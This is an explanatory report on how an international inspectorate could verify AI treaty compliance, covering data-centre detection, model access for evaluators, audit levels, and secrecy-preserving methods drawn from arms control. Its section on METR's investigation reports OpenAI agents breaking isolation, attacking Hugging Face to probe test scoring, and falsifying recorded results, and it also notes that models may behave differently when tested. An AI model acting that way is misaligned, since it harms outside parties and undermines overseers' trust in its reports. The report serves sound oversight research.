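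Researchers' behavior can also reveal a hidden project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. An inspectorate could watch for AI researchers who stop publishing or move together to an obscure employer. These signs are useful hints at best, since companies already keep much of their research secret, and they will become weaker as models do more of the research.

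Combining independent kinds of evidence greatly reduces false alarms. Suppose 5,000 industrial sites draw enough power to hide a cluster, and one of them does. A test that detects 95% of real clusters and wrongly flags 2% of other sites will produce about 100 false alarms. If a second, independent test is equally accurate, both tests will wrongly flag only about two sites, and they will still both detect the real cluster 90% of the time. Power use and heat output aren't independent, since a factory that uses a lot of power gives off a lot of heat. Power use and chip purchases are much closer to independent.

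### How much power 30,000 chips draw

A site's power demand is roughly

$$P = n \times p \times \text{PUE},$$

where *n* is the number of chips, *p* the power each draws with its share of the server and network, and PUE (power usage effectiveness) the ratio of the site's total power to that of its computing equipment. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, needs about 1.4 kW on this basis. The 30,000 chips in the example then draw 42 MW, or about 59 MW with cooling and other overheads at a PUE of 1.4.

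New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, is the largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Its computing equipment alone has a capacity of about 1,037 MW, more than the city of San Diego draws on average. Colossus 2 follows with 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene with 824 MW. The hypothetical site would have about 4% of New Carlisle's capacity. Epoch AI finds data centres below 100 MW harder to detect, and this site would be among them.

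The type of chip also affects how much power a site needs for a given amount of computing power. Epoch AI (2026) projects that Colossus 2 will eventually need 1,531 MW for the equivalent of 1.824 million H100s, or 0.84 kW per H100 equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses Chinese chips, needs 170 MW for the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, or 2.1 kW per H100 equivalent.

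| Hardware | Power for the equivalent of 30,000 H100s | Share of New Carlisle |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 42 MW | 4.1% |
| As planned for Colossus 2 | 25 MW | 2.4% |
| As at Horinger | 63 MW | 6.1% |

A secret Chinese site with domestic chips would therefore be easier to find than one with smuggled American chips. Estimates of power and chip counts are rough even for publicly known sites. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and in November 2026 it lowered its count of the main chip type at Horinger from 118,000 to 104,700.

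Spreading the chips across several sites makes them much harder to find. Each of the six clusters of 5,000 H100s would draw only 7 MW before cooling. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. Better software also makes the search harder. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every eight months, 3,750 chips could do the work of 30,000 after two years while drawing about 5 MW.

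A run at the frontier would be harder to hide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that within two years the largest run could use the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s. Even with hardware as efficient as that planned for Colossus 2, those chips would draw 2,100 MW, twice as much as New Carlisle. An inspectorate could therefore be fairly confident of noticing a secret attempt to overtake the leading developers through scale, but it would be much less likely to notice someone reproducing the dangerous capabilities of a model from two years earlier.

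### Whistle-blowers and interviews

Employees can reveal a small site that leaves hardly any physical trace. Scher and Thiergart expect whistle-blower programmes and interviews to be effective for checking many kinds of claim, including those about models and chip production. These channels need an organisation that can act on the reports it receives. Vitaly Stepanov, who worked for Russia's anti-doping agency, began telling the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) about state-supported doping in 2010. WADA had no power of its own to investigate, and one of its officials eventually put him in touch with a German journalist, whose documentary aired in December 2014. WADA set up a commission of inquiry soon afterwards.

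Stepanov and his wife Yuliya, a runner who had also given evidence, had to leave Russia. In 2016 someone broke into her account in WADA's database, where athletes record their whereabouts. An AI inspectorate would need to keep informants' names in a separate system that very few of its staff can open, because the intelligence services of the inspected states would try to steal them.

Interviews are of little use if witnesses are afraid. Syrian officials sat in on every interview that the OPCW's declaration team held under Assad, and the team gave them copies of the recordings. Inspectors in Iraq in 2002 and 2003 had Security Council authority to interview scientists alone and even take them abroad with their families, but few scientists agreed to talk without a witness or a tape recorder, and none went abroad.

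Fear can greatly reduce the chance that interviews reveal a hidden training run. Suppose 12 of a developer's 300 technical staff know about such a run, and inspectors interview 30 people at random. The inspectors have a 72% chance of picking at least one of the 12. If each of the 12 has a 20% chance of telling the truth when interviewed, the chance of learning about the run is about 21%. If good protection raises each person's chance of telling the truth to 60%, the chance of learning about the run rises to about 52%. Random selection also protects informants, because the company can't tell whether inspectors chose someone by lot or because that person had contacted them.

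Staff at AI companies have reasons to keep quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing employees with the loss of vested shares if they criticised the company. California's SB 53 now protects some whistle-blowers, but mainly when they report to American authorities or to managers in their own company. An engineer who told a foreign inspector about a secret government project could face prosecution for espionage in the United States or China.

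The treaty would therefore have to require each state to change its law so that reporting a suspected violation to the inspectorate is neither a crime nor a breach of contract. Employees would need a way to contact the inspectorate without going through their government. Other member states should promise residence and financial support to those who have to leave their country, since they may lose their careers as well and a legal defence would not meet those needs.

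## What inspectors need to see inside an AI developer

Inspectors who have found all of a developer's data centres and training runs still don't know what the models can do or how staff use them. To find out, they need access to the models, the company's records and its employees. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into black-box, grey-box and white-box. Evaluators with black-box access see only what the model writes. Grey-box access also lets them see some of its internal calculations and retrain it, and white-box access lets them inspect and change everything.

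### From public questions to staff interviews

Inspectors, like anyone else, can question a public model. They can confirm that the product refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, but not whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter blocked the answer. Limits on the number of questions may keep the sample too small for a firm conclusion, and because the model is already public, the test comes too late to prevent its release.

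Developers can also provide a version of the model without safeguards, meaning they have not trained it to refuse and have switched off its filters. If this version fails a test, refusal is a much less likely explanation. Inspectors can be more confident of this if they can read the model's chain of thought, the working text it writes before it answers. The model might still have performed better if inspectors had asked better questions.

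Inspectors who see only a model's text output have trouble detecting rare dangerous answers. If a model gives such an answer once in 10,000 attempts, inspectors need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the developer also shows them the probability of each text fragment, they can calculate the chance of a given answer from a single run, though only for the exact wording they thought to check.

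Inspectors who are allowed to retrain the model can fine-tune it on laboratory protocols, for example, and test it again. If it still fails, they have better grounds for saying that it could not help a weapons maker, although the failure may only mean that they chose poor training examples. They also learn how easily someone could remove the safeguards, which matters most when the developer publishes the weights.

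Inspectors with access to a model's weights and internal activity can follow and alter its calculations as it works. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which such methods exposed dangerous abilities that questioning the model had missed. Inspectors can also confirm that the model they tested is the one the company runs. They can't tell from the weights what tools staff have given the model, or whether the company has another model.

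Training records show which dangerous subjects the training data covered, so inspectors know what to test. Inspectors can use the company's own test transcripts to check whether a reassuring score came from a serious attempt or from a test with the safeguards on. Outside evaluators often get much less. In one case, OpenAI only assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Even with full records, inspectors cannot tell whether the company omitted a training run, so they also need the chip-hour accounts.

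Logs of internal use are the main evidence of what a model has done and with which tools and permissions. An inspector can use them to check whether staff kept to the limits in the company's safety framework. The logs don't show how the model would act in other circumstances, and they may be incomplete or falsified.

Inspectors can learn from interviews whether staff follow the written procedures, how they compiled the records and what those records leave out. An employee may be mistaken or afraid, so an interview on its own proves little, but inspectors can use it to decide which log to ask for next.

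### What outside evaluators get now

The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. In 2025 the American government refocused the center on national security, including weaknesses in foreign models.

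Evaluators often have little time. The British institute and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues explain that in three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find obvious weaknesses with existing methods but can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. During a longer evaluation, however, the developer may change the model so much that the evaluators have tested a version nobody will use.

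*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that access was also shallow. Most evaluators could only query a model and read its answers. A few developers had shown government institutes chains of thought and internal documents. Contracts were usually confidential, and some companies did not name the evaluators they used. The EU's AI Office can now demand far more, and METR had extensive access to Anthropic for its assessment in October 2026, but neither has become the norm.

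Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit should state how much confidence it justifies, on a scale of four levels.

| Assurance level | Time | What auditors see | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters off; chains of thought; some internal information about that system | Yes, after early pilots |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals; samples of training and test logs; compute records; full safety cases; staff in several departments | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
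| 3, high | Several years | All model internals, and any other area of concern | No |
| 4, very high | Continuous | All the company's systems, hardware and decision-making | No |

Auditors at the first two levels can find honest mistakes but are less likely to find fraud. Only the fourth level, which Brundage and colleagues call "treaty-grade", is meant to rule out serious deception by the company. Governments that distrust each other would want that level, but nobody can yet provide it. An inspectorate could get closer to it with powers that private auditors lack, such as counting chips and securing records before a visit. It would still have to tell its members which kinds of deception it could not rule out.

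### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another began to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Most were looking for information about how the test's automatic scoring worked. The main model was the unreleased one mentioned earlier, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was public, accounted for about 5% of the agents. Even thorough tests of OpenAI's public models would therefore have missed the model behind most of the attack.

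Questioning management would not have helped much either. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, although Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes earlier signs of trouble. In mid-July, an honest manager could have told an inspector that nothing was wrong, even though unread logs contained evidence of the attack.

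OpenAI then invited outsiders to investigate. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, produced *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, such as which models took part, what instructions the agents had and whether the agents hid their actions. OpenAI set the period the investigation would cover, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked and what the agents later did to OpenAI's own systems.

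The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers and saw two main sets of records. One was a dump of the agents' message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought. OpenAI first shared about 80 transcripts that it had selected, then added about 200 when the researchers asked for more.

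During the second visit, the researchers checked whether this set of transcripts was complete. They drew 100 messages at random, found that 15 concerned the attack, and could trace only three of those to an agent in their transcripts. With so small a sample, the true share of traceable messages could have been anywhere from about 4% to 48%, but even at 48%, most of the evidence would have been missing. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages, put the share at roughly 30%, and provided a much larger set for the third visit. The final collection held about 1,300 transcripts, and the researchers traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in it.

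An inspectorate should copy this check. It worked because the researchers could compare two records of the same events, much as inspectors can compare chip sales with declared chips. Its weakness is that OpenAI supplied both records. A company that wanted to hide an agent could remove it from the transcripts and the message board before handing them over.

The logs were not fully reliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the recorded results, though METR found only small, obvious experiments of this kind. The researchers also had far too much to read. One person would need more than 30 working years to read all 1,300 transcripts if each ran to only a million text fragments, and many were longer. The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt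 the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and the researchers could not rule out that their AI readers had been deceptive. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) goes too far in treating the episode as evidence against relying on AI to counter AI, since three people could not have done the work in six days without it. But inspectors should have a model from another developer check at least part of the material.

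METR could not compel OpenAI to do anything. Its researchers could not search the company's systems or question the main model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, encrypted and closed even to OpenAI's own researchers. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented outsiders from testing what the model would have done in slightly different conditions. When METR's researchers asked for broader data on 3 August, OpenAI at first preferred to continue without it because collecting it would take too long.

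OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except descriptions of the scope and terms of the researchers' work. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought, down from more than 100 in the private version, and cut some details of how the main model was trained. METR says the cuts removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. The researchers admit that, while drafting, they considered that companies might stop inviting outsiders if the experience went badly. The report appeared on 26 August, four weeks after the agreement.

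Commenters on the forum LessWrong objected to the narrow scope of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* and to OpenAI's power over the text. One argued that no other industry would call such an investigation independent, but another pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the researchers come back for more data. The findings are persuasive to someone who already thinks OpenAI acted in good faith, because the researchers tested the data and published the gaps they found. A Chinese official would have less reason to accept them, since OpenAI chose the dates, supplied all the evidence and could edit the result.

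According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already asked companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. Under a treaty, a serious incident could trigger an inspection automatically, so the company would no longer decide whether to invite inspectors.

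### Why a passed test can mislead

Evaluators may not try hard enough. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 2% of attempts. An inspector who makes five independent attempts has about a 10% chance of seeing it succeed, while an attacker who makes 200 has a 98% chance. Software that lets the model plan, use tools and check its work can also raise its success rate considerably without changing the weights. A report that a model failed should therefore state how many attempts the inspectors made, what tools they provided and how long they worked on improving the result.

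Results also go out of date. A developer may connect the model to a new tool or relax a filter, and outsiders keep finding better ways to use models whose weights are public. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to list its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. An inspectorate could enforce this for models on a developer's own servers by requiring the developer to report changes. For published weights, it would have to repeat the tests on a schedule, because nobody has to tell it about new techniques.

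A model may also behave differently when it is being tested than in ordinary use.

Inspectors may learn little about a company even from a correct result on one system. Judging a developer by its most visible or best-behaved system is a mistake that Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness." A typical developer also has research models, special versions for customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Parts that are safe alone can also be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may carry it out when a program splits the request into innocent-looking steps.

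### Which access creates which risk

Developers have good reasons to limit access. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and someone soon put the full weights on a public file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues led a task force at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, that tried to match each kind of access with the risks it creates. The task force drew on 39 experts and three workshops in late 2025. The table below paraphrases its risk categories and lists the main controls it recommends.

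| Risk | What could happen | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Someone copies the weights or trains an imitation on the model's answers | Sealed computing environments with no export; limits on queries; session logs |
| Rebuilding | Someone learns enough about the training to make a similar model | Access only to what the test needs; review of query patterns |
| Tampering | Someone alters the model or plants a hidden flaw | No separate controls listed |
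| Bypass | Someone learns to get round the safeguards | Retraining in an isolated environment; short test periods; rules for disclosing flaws |
| Misuse | Someone uses the model to do harm | Vetting of evaluators; access according to clearance |
| Leak | Someone exposes secrets by accident | Secure handling; staff training; duty to report incidents |
| Stolen login | An outsider gets in with an evaluator's credentials | Hardware security keys; monitoring for unusual activity |
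| Leftover access | An account stays open after the evaluation | Automatic expiry; checks when the work ends |

The task force then rated each combination as high (H), medium (M) or low (L). A dash means that it saw no relevant risk.

| Access to | Theft | Rebuilding | Tampering | Bypass | Misuse | Leak | Stolen login | Leftover access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | M | L | – | H | M | L | M | M |
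| Model internals, to read | H | M | – | M | M | H | M | – |
| Model internals, to change | M | – | H | H | H | M | M | H |
| Settings and instructions | – | – | L | M | – | M | M | M |
| Training data | – | H | M | L | M | H | M | – |
| Test data and results | – | M | L | M | L | H | M | – |
| Connected tools and software | – | – | – | M | – | – | – | H |
| Computing infrastructure | M | L | M | L | M | M | H | H |

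Permission to change the model has more high risk ratings than any other kind of access, yet the list of controls includes none for tampering. The obvious remedy is to let inspectors retrain only a copy, in an isolated environment, and delete it afterwards. Sharing test results seems to suit both sides. Inspectors can learn a lot from them, and the only high risk rating is for accidental leaks, which careful handling can largely prevent.

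These ratings are expert judgements that Hurel and colleagues call indicative. Google supported the project, which may have led participants to give more weight to developers' worries, though the paper argues against a blanket restriction on access. For an inspectorate, the matrix has two larger gaps. It leaves out logs of internal use and interviews with staff, which were central to METR's work. It also covers only private evaluators, whom a company can vet, bind by contract and sue. A confidentiality clause would not deter an inspector secretly working for a rival government. An inspectorate would therefore have to rely mainly on technical and procedural controls, including methods that answer inspectors' questions without revealing the underlying secrets.

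### The minimum for a meaningful clean report

Inspectors do not need to take a copy of the weights away, since they can run most tests on the developer's own machines. But a report that they found nothing wrong means little unless they had at least the following:

- a list of all the developer's models above an agreed size, including those that only staff use, which they could check against the chip-hour accounts;
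- any model they chose from that list, without safeguards but with the tools that staff give it, and permission to retrain a copy, for at least 20 working days;
- proof that the model they tested was the one in use;
- the company's test transcripts and logs of internal use, from searches that the inspectors designed, with a second set of records to show whether anything was missing;
- private interviews with employees whom they picked themselves;
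- the final decision on their conclusions, even if the developer may ask them to leave out trade secrets.

This is close to the second assurance level of Brundage and colleagues, but it puts more emphasis on internal models and on who controls the evidence. After a serious incident, inspectors could not wait 20 days, so they would begin with the logs and test the model later. The developer would have to preserve a working copy of the model for that testing. If a developer refuses any item on the list, the inspectors should report the refusal in the same sentence as the finding. For example, they could write that they found no dangerous capability in the public model, but that the company did not let them see the models its own staff use.

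## Checking compliance without exposing secrets

Developers and governments will withhold much of what inspectors ask for on the grounds that it is secret. That reason is often legitimate, though sometimes it is an excuse, and an inspectorate that leaks will soon be given less access. Inspectors have therefore looked for ways to check compliance without seeing the underlying data. They have working methods for chemical plants. Methods for nuclear warheads have worked only in trials, and most methods for AI are at an earlier stage.

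### Trade secrets, state secrets and dangerous knowledge

A trade secret is information that is valuable to a company because its competitors don't have it. An AI developer's most important trade secrets are its model weights and training methods. Trade secrets mainly limit what inspectors may copy or take away. A company may let inspectors look if they must keep what they see confidential and can't go to work for a competitor, and money can compensate for some of the damage from a leak.

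State secrecy laws limit who may see certain information. An engineer who explains a warhead's design to a foreign inspector commits a serious crime, even if the inspector has signed a confidentiality agreement. A data centre that runs models for an army or an intelligence service would raise the same problem, and the law might forbid its operator even to tell inspectors which machines do that work.

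Some knowledge is dangerous whoever holds it, such as a working recipe for a nerve agent. When Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme, it handed over drawings of a bomb. The IAEA sealed them in January 2004, and they went to the United States. AI capability evaluations raise the same problem. If a model writes usable instructions for making a virus more contagious, the inspectors have to keep them out of their report. The diplomats on the governing board must then vote on a finding without seeing the main evidence for it.

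A frontier model's weights are worth a great deal to the developer, the developer's government may regard them as a strategic asset, and anyone who copies them can remove the safeguards. Inspectors have secrets too, chiefly their test questions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) treats this tension between transparency and security as one of the main challenges for any AI agreement, along with the difficulty of proving that something did not happen.

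### Covered equipment and blinded instruments

Managed access means negotiated limits on what inspectors see at a site, to protect secrets unrelated to the inspection. Britain tried it in practice inspections at its own defence sites before states signed the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the convention, the host of a challenge inspection may clear papers from offices, cover equipment and keep the inspectors to an agreed route. It may admit only individual inspectors to the most sensitive rooms. If the host refuses to show something, it must make every reasonable effort to prove in another way that what it is hiding is not used for chemical weapons. For example, a host that will not open a radar workshop might let the inspectors analyse a swab from the workshop's air filter.

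The host can also limit how many buildings inspectors may enter but let them choose which ones. At a site with 20 similar buildings, two of which make a nerve agent, inspectors who may enter five have a 45% chance of picking at least one that does. That is a real deterrent, but one such visit would not justify a clean report on the whole site.

The American government tested similar limits in a trial visit to one of its own biological facilities. *U.S. Government Concerns With A Compliance Protocol* (Brown, 2021) reports that the visitors picked up limited proprietary information but grew more suspicious of the areas they could not enter, even where the hosts had offered alternatives. This is one visit, described by an official whose government opposed such inspections, but the reaction is easy to believe, because covering a machine to protect a secret also makes an honest host look less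 honest.

OPCW inspectors can also limit what their instruments show. They analyse samples with a machine that separates the compounds in a mixture, breaks each into charged fragments and weighs the fragments. The pattern of weights identifies the compound. An ordinary readout would also reveal the plant's catalysts, impurities and unannounced products. In blinded mode, the software compares each pattern with a library of listed chemicals and related compounds, and reports only the matches. An inspector can learn that a sample contains no sarin without learning what it does contain. However, the software cannot report a chemical that is missing from the library. If the library had covered only the convention's schedules, the software would not have reported a Novichok agent before June 2020.

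Covers are of little use in a data centre, because the secrets aren't visible. Even an inspector in the same room as a computer "can learn essentially nothing" about its calculations without special tools, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out. Blinded instruments are a better model. Inspectors could run an agreed search program over a developer's logs that returned only the entries matching certain criteria, such as attempts by an agent to reach the internet. Like the chemical library, the program would miss any kind of misconduct nobody had thought to list.

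### A warhead component behind an information barrier

Inspectors who verify the dismantling of nuclear warheads need to know that the object in a container is what the host claims. Radiation measurements can help to establish that, but they also reveal details of the design. An information barrier is a device or procedure that gives inspectors the answer and hides the measurement. In August 2000 American scientists demonstrated one to a Russian delegation at Los Alamos, using a plutonium component from a real weapon. It went roughly like this:

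1. The operators ran the device in open mode on unclassified plutonium, so that the visitors could compare the measurements with the results it displayed.
2. They switched it to secure mode and measured the weapon component in its closed container.
3. One detector recorded the energies of the gamma rays coming through the container wall, and another counted neutrons.
4. A computer in a shielded cabinet, with no outside connection, worked out six properties from these signals. They included whether plutonium was present, whether its mass exceeded an agreed minimum, and whether it was weapons-grade, meaning less than one atom of plutonium-240 for every ten of plutonium-239.
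5. For each property, a green or red light came on. The visitors saw only the lights.
6. If anyone had opened the cabinet, the device would have cut its own power and lost the data.

The Russians could not tell from this what the lights were responding to. American engineers had built the device and could have added a hidden switch that made it show green. If Russian engineers had built it, the Americans would have feared a concealed memory chip that recorded the gamma rays. The host will not let inspectors take such a device home for examination once it has measured a warhead, no matter who built it.

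One remedy is for both sides to agree on a simple design and make several copies. The inspectors then choose at random which copy measures the warhead and which ones they take apart. With ten copies, of which the inspectors use one and dismantle three, a host that has doctored two of them gets away with it only if the inspectors use one doctored copy and dismantle none:

$$\frac{2}{10} \times \frac{8 \times 7 \times 6}{9 \times 8 \times 7} \approx 0.13.$$

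Doctoring more or fewer copies gives the host a lower chance. The calculation assumes that the inspectors recognise a doctored device when they take it apart, so the design has to be simple. British and Norwegian scientists worked on a jointly designed device from 2007 to see whether a country without nuclear weapons could trust the result.

A plain lump of weapons-grade plutonium could also pass most of these tests, so inspectors would need to follow the container from the missile onwards to confirm that it holds a warhead. No arms control treaty has yet used an information barrier to confirm a warhead.

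### Why inspections for biological weapons failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. By 2001 the chairman had produced a 218-page compromise text. On 25 July that year the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support it, even with changes.

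*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gives his reasons, the most important being that inspections would not catch cheats. He put the number of relevant American facilities in the thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, and said it kept changing. Chemical plants that handle the ingredients of warfare agents are few and have recognisable equipment, but almost any sizeable biology laboratory could make a weapon. Counting material would not help either, because, as Brown notes, the bacterium *E. coli* can double every 15 minutes, so one cell could become a billion in under eight hours.

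Mahley also wanted to protect American research on defences against biological attack. His third concern was protecting commercial secrets. A plant's capacity reveals the size of its market, and the arrangement of its equipment can reveal why it is so efficient. He thought companies would have to cover so much that the covers would invite accusations, which competitors could exploit.

American drug companies had raised similar worries. *Industry's Role, Concerns, and Interests* lists the loss of confidential information and unwarranted damage to companies' reputations among their main concerns. But in a joint paper written during the talks, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) and the drug makers' association (PhRMA) both supported annual declarations and challenge investigations. The companies objected to visits that required no suspicion, which they called low-threshold challenge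 inspections.

Commercial secrecy therefore helped to defeat the protocol but probably wasn't decisive. The United States had accepted some risk to its chemical companies' secrets because it expected the inspections to be useful. It expected almost no benefit from biological inspections, so even a modest risk seemed too high. The chemical industry had also helped to design its own inspections. CSIS, a Washington think tank, later cited this as an example when it asked drug and biotechnology experts to plan trial inspections.

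Others disputed the American assessment. Pearson, Dando and Sims, in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called it a "huge mistake". Whitehair and Brugger, in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, report that the United States was the only country at the session that did not support the protocol. They also quote Elisa Harris, a former Clinton administration official, who wrote that the administration would have "embraced" the text. Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, argues that the talks would have reached an impasse anyway, because some states had wanted to weaken the convention all along.

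Members returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group. By late August 2026 they had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of its draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Only five days of negotiation remained, and the Italian ambassador warned that without agreement the process risked "imploding". The group decides by consensus, and CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two countries that had raised objections in recent sessions. It also reports that the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the part on verification.

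The last session began on 7 December. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that António Guterres reminded the delegates that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance. Agreeing on the draft would not change that soon, because it provides only for another working group on compliance and verification.

Large AI data centres are closer to chemical plants than to biology laboratories, because they are few and easy to recognise. Small clusters that fine-tune or distil models are more like the laboratories. Negotiators would have a stronger case against an objection like Mahley's if they concentrated on large sites, where inspections can find something, and asked developers to help design and test the procedures before governments vote on them.

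### Five methods for AI

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and treats the three approaches as complementary. The Safe AI Forum published the paper, by American, Chinese and other authors, on 24 November 2026. It starts from the need to turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims, and stresses that the methods differ in maturity. Secure rooms fit most naturally under oversight, signed records and repeated training under proof, and monitoring devices under infrastructure. Evaluations in protected hardware draw on both proof and infrastructure.

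| Method | Claim checked | What stays hidden | Known weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure room at the developer | What a model can do, or what records contain | Whatever the inspectors don't open; no files leave | The host controls the machines | Usable now |
| Evaluation in protected hardware | A certain model got a certain score | Weights from the inspectors, questions from the developer | The machine's owner can attack it | Small pilots |
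| Signed training records | A model came from certain code and data | The code and data | Missing records and disguised data | Limited versions exist |
| Repeating random slices of training | The recorded training took place | All but a match or mismatch | Small changes slip through | Pilot under construction |
| Monitoring devices | The chips did only the declared work | The raw readings | Imprecision; the device could spy | Pilots for taps; years for meters on chips |

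### Secure rooms

Inspectors in a secure room work on the developer's machines and take away only notes. The host can block radio signals and search inspectors for storage devices as they leave. Inspectors can't memorize two terabytes of weights, but they could remember a new training method, which may take only a sentence to describe. The inspectorate therefore has to choose its staff carefully and limit what they open. It could begin with the expert ratings described in the previous section, which match each kind of access with its risks.

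The greater problem is that the host may show the inspectors something other than what it uses. In 2010 the Chinese company Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, England, where staff with British security clearance examined the code of its telecoms equipment under government supervision. The staff found many faults, but in 2018 and 2019 the centre's oversight board reported that they could not confirm that the code they examined was the same as the code running in British networks. AI inspectors would face the same problem unless equipment they trusted computed the fingerprint of the model in use and compared it with that of the model they had examined.

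### Evaluations inside protected hardware

Confidential computing lets two parties combine their secrets in one machine without showing them to each other. Lawfare explains the principle as running agreed code on private data in a way that lets the other side be certain the result is valid. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes how this could work for an evaluation. The developer supplies its encrypted model and the inspectors supply their encrypted test. Both sides have read the program that will run the test. The hardware runs that program, gives nothing else access to the data, and signs the score.

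The score reveals very little. A test of 200 tasks has 201 possible results, so each result carries less than 8 bits of information, compared with 16 trillion bits in a two-terabyte model. However, inspectors can't read the answers, so if the model fails, they can't tell whether it lacked the knowledge or misunderstood the format, and they can't improve their questions. The method suits a fixed test with an agreed limit much better than an open-ended search for dangerous abilities.

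Britain's AI Security Institute has already run a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops such methods. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers confidential computing usable today, at limited scale, for low-sensitivity calculations. It thinks highly sensitive calculations need serious investment in data centre security first.

That caution is justified, since the developer has the machine in its own building and has plenty of time to attack it. In October 2025 American researchers described a device costing under $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract keys that the hardware uses to prove it is genuine. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 weaknesses found during 2024 in its own and AMD's protection technologies. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in the hardware itself, and replacing four million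 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Chinese inspectors would also have to trust security features designed by an American company.

### Signed records of training

The log fingerprints proposed earlier don't stop a developer from writing false logs. To prevent that, each chip could sign the records with a secret key that its owner can't read. At the end of a job, the chip would sign a statement containing the fingerprints of the code, the data and the resulting weights, so that inspectors could trace a model back to its training without seeing any of the three.

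Developers can already use a limited, openly published version of such certificates. It shows that a record is authentic, but not that the developer has handed over every record. Baker and colleagues outline a stronger version in which the chip starts only with approved system software, so the operator can't turn off the record-keeping. This requires chips more secure than those on the market.

A fingerprint also doesn't reveal what is in a file. A developer could disguise recipes for nerve agents as ordinary text, and the signature would still be valid. Inspectors would need a second program to examine the data inside the protected hardware, and nobody has yet shown that such a program can detect data that has been carefully disguised. Even so, the idea has support in China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), Dong, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, favours tamper-evident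 records and cryptographic proof that outsiders can check.

### Repeating part of a training run

Inspectors who don't trust the developer's chips can repeat some of the work on their own. For the hypothetical 116-day run on 30,000 chips, the procedure might look like this:

1. The developer divides the run into 10,000 slices of about 17 minutes. At the end of each slice it saves the weights and sends the inspectors a fingerprint of them, along with fingerprints of the code and data.
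2. After the run, the inspectors draw 300 slices at random.
3. The developer loads the starting weights, code and data for those slices into a trusted cluster, a set of computers with no outside connection.
4. The cluster repeats the training and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones.
5. Only the words "match" or "no match" leave the room.

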